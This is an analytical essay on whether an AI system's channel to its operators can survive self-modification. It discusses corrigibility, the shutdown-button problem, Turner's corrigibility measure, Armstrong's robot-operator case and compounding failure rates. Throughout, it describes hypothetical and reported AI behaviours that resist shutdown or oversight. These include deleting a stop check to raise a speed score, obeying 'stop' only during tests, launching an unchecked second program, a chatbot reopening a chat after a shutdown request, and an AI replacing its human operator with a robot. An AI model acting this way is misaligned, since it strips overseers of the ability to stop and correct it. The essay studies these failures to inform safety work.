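# Can an AI's communication channel to its operators be preserved through self-modification?

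## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI system's operators are the people entitled to instruct it, correct it and shut it down. They do this through a channel, which is the whole path by which their messages reach the system and change its behaviour, and by which its reports return. Some AI systems can now edit the software they run on, and AI companies use their models to write much of the code for the next ones. Either kind of change can cut the channel. The question is whether designers can make the channel an invariant, meaning a property that holds at the start and still holds after every permitted change.

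Suppose an agent works through a queue of software jobs. After each step, its program checks a file and halts if the operators have written "stop" there. The operators ask the agent to make its own program faster. The new version must give the same results as the old one on fifty sample jobs, and the less time it takes the better. The agent returns a version that passes on all fifty jobs in a third of the time but no longer reads the file. Nobody notices until an operator writes "stop" and the agent keeps working.

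This could happen by mistake, if the agent moves the file to another folder while tidying the program and the operators keep writing to the old one. It could also result from optimisation. Opening a file after every step takes time, and none of the fifty jobs contains a stop message, so deleting the check improves the score and breaks nothing that the test measures. Any sufficiently thorough search for faster code will tend to find that deletion, whether or not the system doing the search has any stake in staying on. Or the agent could delete the check to serve its goal, because a version that nobody can stop will finish more jobs.

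The edited code may be identical whether the score or the goal led to the deletion, but the two cases need very different remedies. Adding a fifty-first job with a stop message would expose the mistake and remove the reward for the shortcut. It would do much less against an agent whose goal favours the deletion, which has reason to write code that obeys "stop" during the test and ignores it afterwards, or to keep the check and launch a second program without one.

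The set-up is close to a test that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs whenever it releases a model. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, describes the task. Claude must make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as it can, and the program must still pass a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic points out that the speed-up depends heavily on how slow the starting code was. The test doesn't involve stop messages, but a model that can rewrite code that thoroughly can also remove a great deal that no check covers.

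### Agents, utility and the argument that goals protect themselves

An agent, in the sense that matters here, is a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on some goal. Economists describe the goal with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. Since actions rarely have certain results, the agent weighs each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility:

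$$E[U \mid a] = \sum_{o} p(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $p(o \mid a)$ is the probability of an outcome given the action, and $U(o)$ is its utility. An expected-utility maximiser takes whichever action has the largest sum. It "prefers" an action only in the sense that the action has the largest sum.

Suppose the agent with the job queue has a utility function that counts finished jobs. It has 1,000 to do, and it puts the chance that the operators will stop it halfway at 10%. If it keeps the stop check, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 500 = 950. If it deletes the check, which takes effort equivalent to five jobs, its expected utility is 995, so it deletes the check. If the chance of being stopped were 0.1%, keeping the check would be worth 999.5, and the agent would leave it alone. The break-even point is 1%. The agent therefore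 removes the channel only when the expected loss from being stopped exceeds the utility it gives up to delete the check, and that second amount falls as the agent gets better at rewriting software.

Steve Omohundro (2008), then at Self-Aware Systems, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, which he called "drives", unless something explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a robot whose utility function rewards winning chess games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so almost any plan in which it stays plugged in scores higher. The robot therefore has a reason to stay plugged in, even without a fear of death or a built-in instinct of self-preservation. The same reasoning applies to nearly any other goal that takes time to achieve.

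The same reasoning applies to changes to the robot's goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expects the robot to resist if someone tries to add checkers to its utility function, because it judges the change by its current utility function, and a robot that also cares about checkers will play less chess. This goal-preservation argument gives the robot a reason to block an instruction to do something different from then on, just as the self-protection argument gives it a reason to block an instruction to stop. Operators use a channel mainly to send these two kinds of instruction.

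Omohundro allows exceptions. In a transcript of a talk he gave in 2008, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists three:

- a utility function that refers to its own stored value, so that the agent scores best by changing what is stored;
- a utility function so large that deleting unused parts of it saves worthwhile storage;
- a conflict in which the agent gains by visibly adopting a taste for retaliation, because the threat deters attackers.

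He thought the first two were unlikely in practice. His later essay adds a case closer to the operators' position, where a system may accept a change of goal because the alternative, such as being shut down, is worse according to its current goals. If that is right, a working off-switch gives operators some influence over the agent's goals as well as its operation, and they lose both if the agent removes the switch.

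Omohundro argues that an agent has strong reason to modify itself, because making an algorithm faster takes effort once and benefits the agent for as long as it runs. But a mistake could produce a successor that pursues a different goal, so he expects such systems to study themselves closely before they change anything. He doubts that a ban on self-modification would work. An agent denied access to its machine code, or given an aversion to altering itself, could still build a separate agent to do the forbidden computation, or run a new layer of software on top of the old one and modify that layer.

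By default, an agent of this kind has reason to check that every rewrite preserves its utility function, but no comparable reason to check that a rewrite preserves the stop file, unless the stop file somehow figures in that function. Its designers would therefore have to build in the preservation of the channel.

The argument assumes that capable systems behave like expected-utility maximisers. Omohundro supports this with a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In his statement of it, an agent whose choices do not fit any utility function can lose resources without gaining anything. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will spend money driving in circles. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws, and so would gradually become more like an expected-utility maximiser.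 This describes the limit of self-improvement, but does not establish how close a given system is to it. Today's language models are trained on text and feedback, and no engineer writes a utility function into them. Whether they resist being stopped therefore has to be tested by experiment, and researchers have run such tests.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

If the default is resistance, the obvious aim is a system without the default. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave this aim its name and its usual definition. Three of the four researchers, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four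 features as a minimum:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. It therefore creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

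To make the problem small enough for mathematics, they then reduce all correction to a single button that means "stop". They do not expect anyone to bolt such buttons onto real agents. The button is a model, useful because shutdown is the crudest correction there is, and a method that cannot secure even that will hardly secure anything subtler. The programmers have a first attempt at stating their goals, the utility function $U_N$, which may contain errors. They also have a second function, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one function $U$ that meets at least these requirements:

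1. $U$ gives the agent reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. $U$ gives it no reason to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. $U$ gives it no reason to press the button itself, or to cause others to press it.
4. $U$ gives it reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises $U_N$.

The agent is banned from causing a press of the shutdown button, as well as from preventing one, because the reward for shutting down can be too large or too small. An agent that gains by being switched off, but cannot reach the button, might do deliberate harm to frighten its programmers into pressing it.

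Most of these conditions concern an existing agent and an existing button. Only two concern preserving the channel through self-modification: the feature that keeps the programmers' ability to correct the system intact as it changes, and the requirement that successors obey shutdown. The feature is broader because it covers every kind of correction, while the requirement covers a single command. The requirement does not mention self-modification, but it still applies, since an agent that rewrites its own program has in effect built a successor and handed over to it. In the opening example, the agent that returned the faster program broke this requirement, whatever its reasons. An agent with the tendency to repair safety measures might have noticed that its new program no longer read the stop file, and put the check back.

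The successor requirement is also the one that remained unsolved. Soares and colleagues prove that their main candidate, which makes being stopped and continuing equally valuable to the agent, fails it entirely, and they knew of no design that met all five requirements. Part of the difficulty is that the requirement conflicts with the instruction to maximise $U_N$ otherwise, because building a successor that listens for a stop command takes time and computing power away from the main goal. The 2015 paper leaves open how much the agent should devote to this. Some limit is needed, because an agent told to use whatever it takes could pour its resources into repeatedly verifying that it can still shut down.

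### Self-modification in late 2026

In 2015 all this concerned hypothetical machines. Programmers could stop any existing system and change it as they liked. The four researchers expected correction to become difficult once systems were capable enough, especially if those systems had built subsystems or rewritten themselves extensively. AI systems now routinely do both in modest forms.

The smallest form of self-modification is an agent editing the software around it. A coding agent with write access to its own working folder can change the scripts it uses as tools, the instructions it reads at startup, and the notes it keeps as memory between sessions. These edits don't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that store what it has learned, but they can still change its behaviour, for example through a note telling later sessions to skip a slow approval step. Agents also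 hand work to other agents. Anthropic describes systems that run code themselves and delegate hours of work in this way. Each agent they launch is a subagent in the sense of the 2015 requirement, even if it lasts only an afternoon.

The larger form is writing code for the next generation of models. The available figures come from the companies themselves, which have products to sell, and they count different things. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025, counting lines that went into production. The prospectus for its stock-market listing gives a figure of more than 90% of "contributions" for September 2026. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the prospectus does not define a contribution or disclose how much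 of the generated code reaches production without human edits, and Anthropic concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Part of the rise from 80% to 90% may therefore come from the change of measure. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

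Typing code is a small part of designing a successor, and we can't tell who decides what the code is for from the share of lines a model writes. Anthropic's estimate of who directs the work, also self-reported, is more relevant. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company rated Claude as "leading" 26% of its model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. Leading a task here means completing most of it from a high-level prompt while still under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company that month.

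METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It did not examine the share of code. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the finding may hold only for well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and the researchers guess that AI assistance explains the speed-up.

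People still choose the goals of this work and start the training runs, so no laboratory has the self-rewriting agent of the 2015 paper. But laboratories have a growing volume of changes and a limited number of people to read them. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. The reviewer could also miss a deleted stop check, particularly if no test covers it.

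Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in an amended filing of November 2026, said it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successive frontier models with full autonomy and no meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. In an earlier essay, the company said that the rare misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and less understood with each generation as models build their successors. This concern applies to the communication channel as much as to any other property.

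## What counts as a channel to the operators

In the opening example the program either read the stop file or didn't. Most channels can fail in less obvious ways. A system may read every message it receives and still be out of its operators' control, because somebody else is writing the messages, or because it no longer understands them as the operators do. A path between operators and system works as a channel if it meets four conditions:

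1. The connection works, so that what one end sends reaches the other.
2. The messages come from the real operators.
3. The messages keep their meaning, so that the system takes them to refer to what the operators had in mind.
4. The messages change what the system does.

A modification can break any one of these and leave the other three alone.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret it was keeping for someone other than its owner, although it could have asked that person to change a password. The owner used the same server, and the researchers think the agent failed to realise that the deletion would cut the owner off too. If the owner's instructions had reached the agent only by email, the owner would have lost the channel, even though the agent hadn't set out to escape anyone's control.

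A channel can keep working but carry instructions from someone other than the operators. Suppose the agent with the job queue moves its instruction file into a folder that it shares with its subagents. If a subagent writes "ignore stop messages until the queue is empty" in the file, the agent understands and follows the instruction even though no operator wrote it.

The meaning of a command can also change unnoticed. For example, an old program might run one job at a time and end when an operator writes "stop". A new version might run twenty jobs at once but apply "stop" only to the first job on its list, so the other nineteen would continue.

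A message can arrive, be genuine and make sense, but still change nothing. In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey at Oxford and Tom Everitt at DeepMind imagine a very capable chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. When a user asks it to shut down, it opens a new chat window and continues the conversation.

Reports from the system to its operators can fail in the same four ways as commands. A rewrite may remove the logging, so the operators receive nothing. The old version's logger may keep running after the new version has taken over, so the operators read about a program that no longer does the work. The new version may log in a shorthand that the operators misread. Or a status page may show "running normally" whatever happens. A report is useful only if it depends on what the system does, just as a command is useful only if it affects what the system does.

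Operators who get no reports can still send commands, but they have no good way to decide which ones to send. Carey and Everitt note that a user who knows nothing about an agent can stay safe by always asking it to shut down, and that a user who knows more about the agent's future behaviour can stay safe with fewer shutdowns. Language models write out some of their reasoning in words, which gives operators a kind of report that older software did not provide, and researchers have begun to measure how readable that reasoning is.

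### Measuring how far operators can change a system

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a number for the strength of this kind of control in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021). A policy here is a rule that fixes which action to take in each situation. In Turner's model a human and an AI each have one. At every step both act, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed function works out each player's next policy from the current policy, the state and both actions. Neither player controls this function. It stands for facts about the world, such as the fact that typing at a certain terminal rewrites the AI's program. The measure, policy-modification corrigibility, is

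$$C(\pi^{AI}_t \mid s_t, n) = \max_{p(\Pi^{H})} I\left(\pi^{H}_t ;\, \pi^{AI}_n \mid s_t, \pi^{AI}_t\right)$$

Here $\pi^{H}_t$ is the human's policy now, $\pi^{AI}_n$ is the AI's policy at a later time $n$, $s_t$ is the present state of the world, $\Pi^{H}$ is the set of policies the human could think of, and $I$ is mutual information.

Mutual information is the amount that learning one quantity tells you about another. Its unit is the bit, which is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. For two quantities $X$ and $Y$,

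$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If $X$ and $Y$ have nothing to do with each other, $p(x,y)$ equals $p(x)p(y)$, every logarithm is zero, and so is the sum.

The smallest possible channel is a stop button. The human's policy is either to press or not to press, and the AI's later policy is either to halt or to work. Suppose the two human policies are equally likely and the AI always obeys. Only two combinations occur, press-and-halt and no-press-and-work, each with probability ½. Each contributes ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½, so the total is 1 bit. If the AI instead misreads 11% of presses as non-presses, and vice versa at the same rate, the two correct combinations have probability 0.445 each and the two mistaken ones 0.055 each. The total is then about 0.5 bits. An 11% error rate halves the capacity because nobody at the other end can tell which 11% were misread.

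| How the AI responds | Chance it halts after a press | Chance it halts without a press | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| Misreads 11% both ways | 89% | 11% | about 0.5 bit |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 100% | 1 bit |
| Always halts | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

Turner's formula takes a maximum because people may use a channel very unevenly. Operators who press a perfect stop button on one occasion in a thousand send only about 0.011 bits per occasion, because nearly every message is predictable. The maximum is still 1 bit per occasion, which is what the button would carry if they pressed it half the time.

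An AI that always does the opposite of what it's told also scores 1 bit. Operators who know about the reversal can still control it by pressing the button when they want it to work, but operators who don't know will press the button in an emergency and the AI will carry on. Turner himself points out this possibility. The measure counts how many different things the human can make the AI become, regardless of whether it becomes what the human asked for.

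Carey and Everitt define obedience separately. Let $H=0$ mean that the human requests shutdown and $S=0$ that the system, including any subagents, has shut down. The agent is obedient if

$$P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$$

This is the table's column for what happens after a press. The AI that always halts passes this test with a capacity of zero, so obedience doesn't guarantee capacity either. The "do" means that someone sets the request by hand, whether or not it would have come up otherwise. Without it the test would be much weaker. The program with the deleted check never disobeyed a stop message in its tests because it never received one, which Carey and Everitt call obedience "on distribution". Finding out whether a rewrite has kept the channel requires sending the message or proving what would happen if it were sent.

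Turner's measure also ignores how harmful or difficult a correction is for the human. An AI that killed the human just before adopting the policy the human had requested would score well. The pseudonymous commenter tailcalled, in *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, describes a milder case in which a human is locked in a box with a computer that gives full control of the AI to anyone who types the password. The human could in principle type it, so the measure is high. tailcalled worries mainly about an AI that tries to maximise the measure. Such an AI would do best to offer changes to its behaviour in situations that never arise, because a change that mattered might stop it from offering more. It could also respond only to human policies that no human would ever adopt.

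Another commenter objected that the measure counts good and bad policies equally. Suppose there are 10³⁰ good policies for an AI and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. A free choice among the good ones scores about 100 bits, and a free choice among the bad ones scores higher, at about 166, although every option is bad. The commenter suggested weighting the changes by how much people care about them, and treating a policy as less accessible the harder it is to find and switch to.

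Turner replied to tailcalled that he was measuring one part of corrigibility and had not proposed a way to achieve it, and his post warns that a capable AI should not optimise the measure. This answers the complaint about maximising, but it doesn't make the measure a good invariant. An AI that was only required to keep the measure from falling could replace its stop button with many settings for the colour of its status page.

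The measure is better at detecting damage on the human side. If an AI manipulates people into installing the same new policy whatever they originally wanted, the human's policy makes no difference to the result and the mutual information is zero. Honest persuasion leaves people with different aims making different choices, so the mutual information stays above zero. But Turner's worked example, in which a human and an AI decide the colour of a room, lists which of the AI's actions count as manipulation. As one reader remarked, an AI outside a toy model could use any method the designer forgot to list.

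### The robot operator

Turner's formula includes a term for the human's policy, and someone has to decide which part of the world that term refers to. In *Corrigibility thoughts II* (2017), Stuart Armstrong, one of the four researchers who defined corrigibility in 2015, shows how much depends on that decision.

Suppose an operator watches an AI and presses a button when the AI needs correcting. The designers have to tell the AI what a correction is, and they pick something physical and exact, such as the press of the button or the electric charge it sends down a wire. Even if they succeed in everything else, so that the AI protects the button and the wire and never manipulates the operator, the AI can still replace the operator with a robot. When the robot presses the button, the charge runs down the wire and the AI accepts the correction, with every object the designers named still in working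 order.

The AI could do this without a grudge against the operator. If the operator is not part of the definition, a person and a robot that presses at the same moments are equivalent to the AI, and its choice between them depends on small considerations. Replacing the operator takes effort, the operator may know things that the robot wouldn't, and a rough rule against harming people might be enough to prevent it. Armstrong also lists three reasons the AI might prefer the robot. Reading the operator's knowledge directly from the brain might be more efficient than waiting for the operator to act on it. Some learning agents cannot gain by shifting the average result of their corrections but can gain by changing how much the results vary, which a robot would let them do. And an AI that really aims to preserve the channel might observe that people die and conclude that a robot is safer. The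 last reason is the most awkward for anyone who hopes to make the channel an invariant, because the AI removes the operator in order to preserve the channel as defined.

In terms of the one-bit button, the capacity from button to AI is still 1 bit after the replacement, so an engineer who tests the wire will find nothing wrong, even though the capacity from person to AI has dropped to zero.

Armstrong sees three possible solutions: define the operator properly, which he considers very hard, protect the operator physically and mentally, or hope that the AI learns early on not to harm operators. A reader called The_Jaded_One thought the definition might be easy and suggested telling the AI that its operator is the agent that created it. Armstrong answered that a physical event seems much easier to define than an operator or a subagent. Self-modification makes the suggestion look even worse,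 because the agent that creates a successor is the previous version of the AI. The successor would take its orders from that version and have no obligation to the original programmers.

Another participant proposed defining the operator implicitly, as whatever controls the input channel, much as a boat can travel with the wind by using a sail instead of a wind sensor and a motor, without anyone having to define the wind. A critic replied that the AI would then obey anything that could control the operator. The proposer accepted this, arguing that whoever controls the operator could replace the whole AI anyway, and that operators can be expected to guard themselves as carefully as they guard the machine. The critic responded that once the AI can subvert its operator, it controls its own input, so by this definition it has become its own operator without any change of goal. The proposer answered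 that an AI doing what its operator wants won't subvert its operator, because the operator doesn't want it to. A further objection was that many things influence the input channel, including the operator's spouse and the director of the film the operator watched last night.

The disagreement over takeover is about when the AI applies the definition. If it identifies the operator before it acts, a takeover goes against that person's wishes. If it applies the definition to the situation its action would create, the AI is already the operator and has gone against nobody's wishes. A rule for self-modification would therefore have to identify the operators before the change. Because staff leave and companies change hands, it would also have to allow new operators, but only when the current ones appoint them. The rule would not prevent the wrong people from gaining the position lawfully.

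### When the system's concepts change

Designers could respond to the robot operator by defining the operator with a concept, "the human beings responsible for the system", instead of by wires. But a concept depends on an ontology, the set of things and states that a system uses to describe the world, and a system that rewrites itself may change its ontology. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what happens to an agent's goal when this occurs.

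His example is an agent that uses classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The wording of the goal is the same, but the agent can no longer determine which states satisfy it. The same could happen to a standing instruction from the operators, including one that defines who the operators are.

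De Blanc's solution is to translate each new state into old ones. If $U$ assigns utilities to the states of the old ontology, and $\varphi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that the new state $s$ corresponds to the old state $s'$, then the utility of the new state is

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \varphi(s' \mid s)\, U(s')$$

To find $\varphi$, de Blanc also looks for a translation in the other direction, and chooses the two together so that each model can be used in place of the other. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts. The two models should also give similar predictions of what the agent's sensors will show. De Blanc adds up the mismatches and has a program search for the pair of translations with the smallest total.

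He tried it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to be at the right-hand end, but then discovers that the corridor has five. In the best of ten searches, the two squares at each end of the new corridor corresponded to the two at the same end of the old one, and the middle square corresponded almost equally to the old second and third squares. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other square had 0, which is what most people would expect.

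The ends of a corridor are easy, because the agent can see when it has reached one. Suppose instead that the operators had told the agent to stand on the third square. In the old corridor, that was both the third from the left and the second from the right. In the new one those are different squares, and by de Blanc's numbers the second from the right has a utility of 1 and the third from the left about 0.5. Operators who had been counting from the left would find their agent one square too far to the right, even though it had received their message, recognised them as its operators and tried to obey. The translation can't do better, because an operator's instruction is made of labels, and de Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels the states.

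He presents the method as a first attempt. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, needs too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. But a self-modifying system may replace its sensors, including the one through which it would receive a stop message.

The article *ontology identification* considers the seemingly precise goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Even with this goal, the agent's representation of a carbon atom may change over time. A thesis from the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that researchers have been treating several problems as one, though they differ in difficulty and need different methods. One large category is a change of granularity, where the new model divides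 the world more or less finely. The corridor seems to belong there. The disappearing atoms look harder, since there are no atoms left to divide.

An agent would not need to translate its goal if its designers defined that goal by what its sensors receive, since those signals stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this for goals because a signal is only a stand-in for the events people care about, and the agent may find a way to manipulate it. Defining a channel by its signals brings back the problem of Armstrong's robot. If "stop" means a charge on a wire, the definition survives any change in the system's theory of physics, but anyone, including the robot, can produce the charge. Defining "stop" as a decision by the responsible humans excludes the robot, but only while the system keeps the same idea of a responsible human.

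Even the word "stop" needs interpretation. Carey and Everitt observe that an agent can't be obedient without a concept of shutdown. Pulling the plug is enough for a simple machine, but switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has handed its work to other agents might achieve nothing. Carey and Everitt suggest that shutdown should ideally mean that the agent stops influencing the world and hands back control responsibly. This is much harder to check than whether a process has halted.

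Reports help somewhat. Before a new version takes over, the system can tell its operators how that version would carry out each standing instruction, including "stop", and they can correct any mistakes. They would have caught the error in the corridor this way. But a system whose concepts have moved far from people's may be unable to write a report they can understand.

### Corrigible agents, honest agents and good results

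A channel can meet all four conditions even if the agent would cut it given the chance. If the off-switch is in a locked room that the agent can't reach, the channel is intact whatever the agent's disposition. An intact channel therefore doesn't show that the agent is corrigible, because corrigibility is a matter of disposition. A corrigible agent can also lose its channel by accident, for example when a storm brings down the cable.

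Whether an agent is honest is separate from whether reports reach the operators. An agent may lie in its summaries while logging software that it can't alter still gives the operators a true record. Another agent may say nothing false but choose which truths to tell so that the operators do what it wants. In 2018 nobody knew how to guarantee honest reports. Armstrong (2018) wrote in *The limits of corrigibility* that even getting informative or accurate answers from an AI was an unsolved problem. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment that nobody had yet worked out exactly what corrigibility was.

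Carey and Everitt need two properties besides obedience to show that an agent produces a good result. The human must be vigilant, which means requesting shutdown whenever, given what the human can observe, letting the agent continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down. The agent must be cautious, which means that shutting it down never leaves the human worse off than a neutral level of zero. When continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The expected utility is therefore at least that of always shutting down, which is at least zero because the agent is cautious.

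If the user isn't vigilant, an obedient agent can do harm while the user is too distracted to say "stop". Without caution, the agent can make itself so indispensable that a sensible user never dares to say "stop". Even with all three properties, some manipulation remains possible. The agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue because the overall effect was still positive.

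An AI can also produce good results without a working channel. One version of Carey and Everitt's chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user says, yet it works out what the user really wants and shuts down whenever it should. Its results alone would not reveal a problem. But if the user's wishes change and the user now wants only to be obeyed, the chatbot's expected utility falls to −1, when shutting it down would have given 0, and no instruction from the user can correct it. A long run of good results is therefore weak evidence that the channel works, and operators who want to know have to test the channel itself.

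## What an invariant is, and whether preservation can be proved

To show that a property is an invariant, programmers prove two things: it holds at the start, and if it holds before a permitted change, it also holds afterwards. Let $s_0$ be the first version of a system, $M$ the set of permitted changes, and $P(s)$ the statement that version $s$ has the property. The two things to prove are

$$P(s_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(s) \Rightarrow P(m(s)) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } m \in M$$

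If the first version of a system has a property and every permitted change preserves it, then every later version has it too, however many changes came before. Banking software keeps the total of all accounts constant in this way. Each transfer adds to one account exactly what it takes from another, so the programmers don't need to know who will pay whom.

The agent with the job queue halted on "stop" in its first version. But its operators permitted any rewrite that passed fifty sample jobs, and some of those rewrites delete the check for "stop". Halting on "stop" was therefore never an invariant, even while the agent did it. If the operators declare that they permit only changes that keep the check, the second condition holds by definition, but they still have to work out which changes those are.

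A property can also be too weak to prove by induction on its own. Suppose the operators add a test that rejects any rewrite without the stop check. One rewrite could keep the check but drop the test, and the next could then drop the check, with nothing left to reject it. The property has to be that the program obeys "stop" and accepts no rewrite that removes either the stop check or the test. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes the same point about agents. It says that a set of properties "tiles" when an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. A desirable property rarely tiles alone, because every other property that the argument relies on has to tile too. Tiling concerns what the agent would choose, but an invariant can also hold because the agent cannot break it.

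### What has to stay the same

The strictest requirement is that the same component stays in place, so the code that reads the stop file must remain identical, byte for byte. This is easy to check, but it rules out repairs and moves to new hardware. A theorem in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why a program that can rewrite all of itself can't guarantee this permanence by its structure alone. The theorem's idealised program can become any other program through some sequence of rewrites, and every region of its code changes along some such sequence. A rule for accepting rewrites only affects which sequence the program follows. The component lasts as long as that rule does, unless something outside the program protects it.

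Designers could instead require the channel to keep the same function. The code could change as long as each message still had the same effect, so a faster program could replace the stop file with a signal that interrupts the work at once. To verify this, someone has to specify the function and show that the new code performs it for every message, including untested ones. The requirement would also prevent operators from adding a "pause" command or revoking a former employee's right to send "stop", because either would change what some message does.

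A third version preserves the function unless the operators authorise a replacement. Cryptographic keys show how this can work. Suppose the operators sign each command with a private key, and the system checks the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not produce them. The operators need to replace the keys from time to time, because otherwise a thief who copied the private key could send commands forever. But if the system could replace the public key by itself, it could install one whose private key it holds and then sign its own commands. The usual rule avoids both problems by having the system accept a new key only if the message announcing it is signed with the old one.

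The invariant is then that the key in force is either the original or one that the holder of the previous key approved. Even after a new key takes over and the system rejects signatures it used to accept, an unbroken chain of signatures leads back to the original key.

This rule preserves authority without freezing anything, but it gives that authority to whoever holds the key. A thief with the current key can authorise a new one and lock the operators out, and operators who lose their key can't authorise anything. Operators can reduce both risks by requiring signatures from, say, three of five keys. A signature also shows only that the key holder approved the change. If the system described the change misleadingly, the chain of signatures is intact even though the operators approved something they didn't want.

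### How small failures add up

A proof of preservation covers every change. Without one, the operators depend on each change having a low chance of breaking the channel. If the chance is $\varepsilon$ each time and the changes are independent, the channel survives $n$ of them with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

With 99.9% reliability per change, the chance of an intact channel after 1,000 changes is about 37%.

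| Chance that one change breaks the channel | Intact after 1,000 changes | Intact after 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% |

Claude can ship more than 800 fixes in a month, so 1,000 changes is not many. For the channel to have a 99% chance of lasting through 1,000 changes, the chance of failure per change has to be about 1 in 100,000. Testing can hardly establish a rate that low, because operators would need about 300,000 trial changes without a single failure to be 95% confident in it.

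The figure of 37% assumes that each change breaks the channel independently of the others. Suppose instead that one system in a thousand has a design flaw that breaks the channel at the first change, and the others have no flaw. Then the channel survives all 1,000 changes in 99.9% of systems. Or suppose that exactly one of the 1,000 changes, chosen at random, is certain to break the channel. Each change still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the channel, but the channel doesn't survive in any system.

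The 99% figure holds however the failures are related. The probability that at least one change fails is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 1% for a thousand changes at 1 in 100,000 each.

But this holds only if the rate stays at 1 in 100,000, which is doubtful under self-modification for two reasons. First, the changes are not random samples, because a search for faster code favours those that delete unrewarded checks. Second, each version inherits damage from the last, so a change that weakens the tests makes the next failure more likely. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) therefore separates changes with local effects from changes that affect later updates, and examines how selection and inheritance can sustain or amplify a risk. A failure rate measured on the first hundred versions may be a poor predictor of the rate in the next hundred.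 The calculation also assumes that a lost channel stays lost, which would be too pessimistic for a system disposed to restore it.

If the changes never end, any constant nonzero failure rate eventually destroys the channel. The rate has to fall fast enough that the chances of failure at each change add up to a finite sum. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) makes this one of two conditions for safe self-improvement and describes a system that meets it as "almost surely" safe. This description is too strong. If the first change has a 1 in 4 chance of doing harm, the second 1 in 9, the third 1 in 16 and so on, the sum is about 0.64, but if the changes are independent, the system has only an even chance of never failing.

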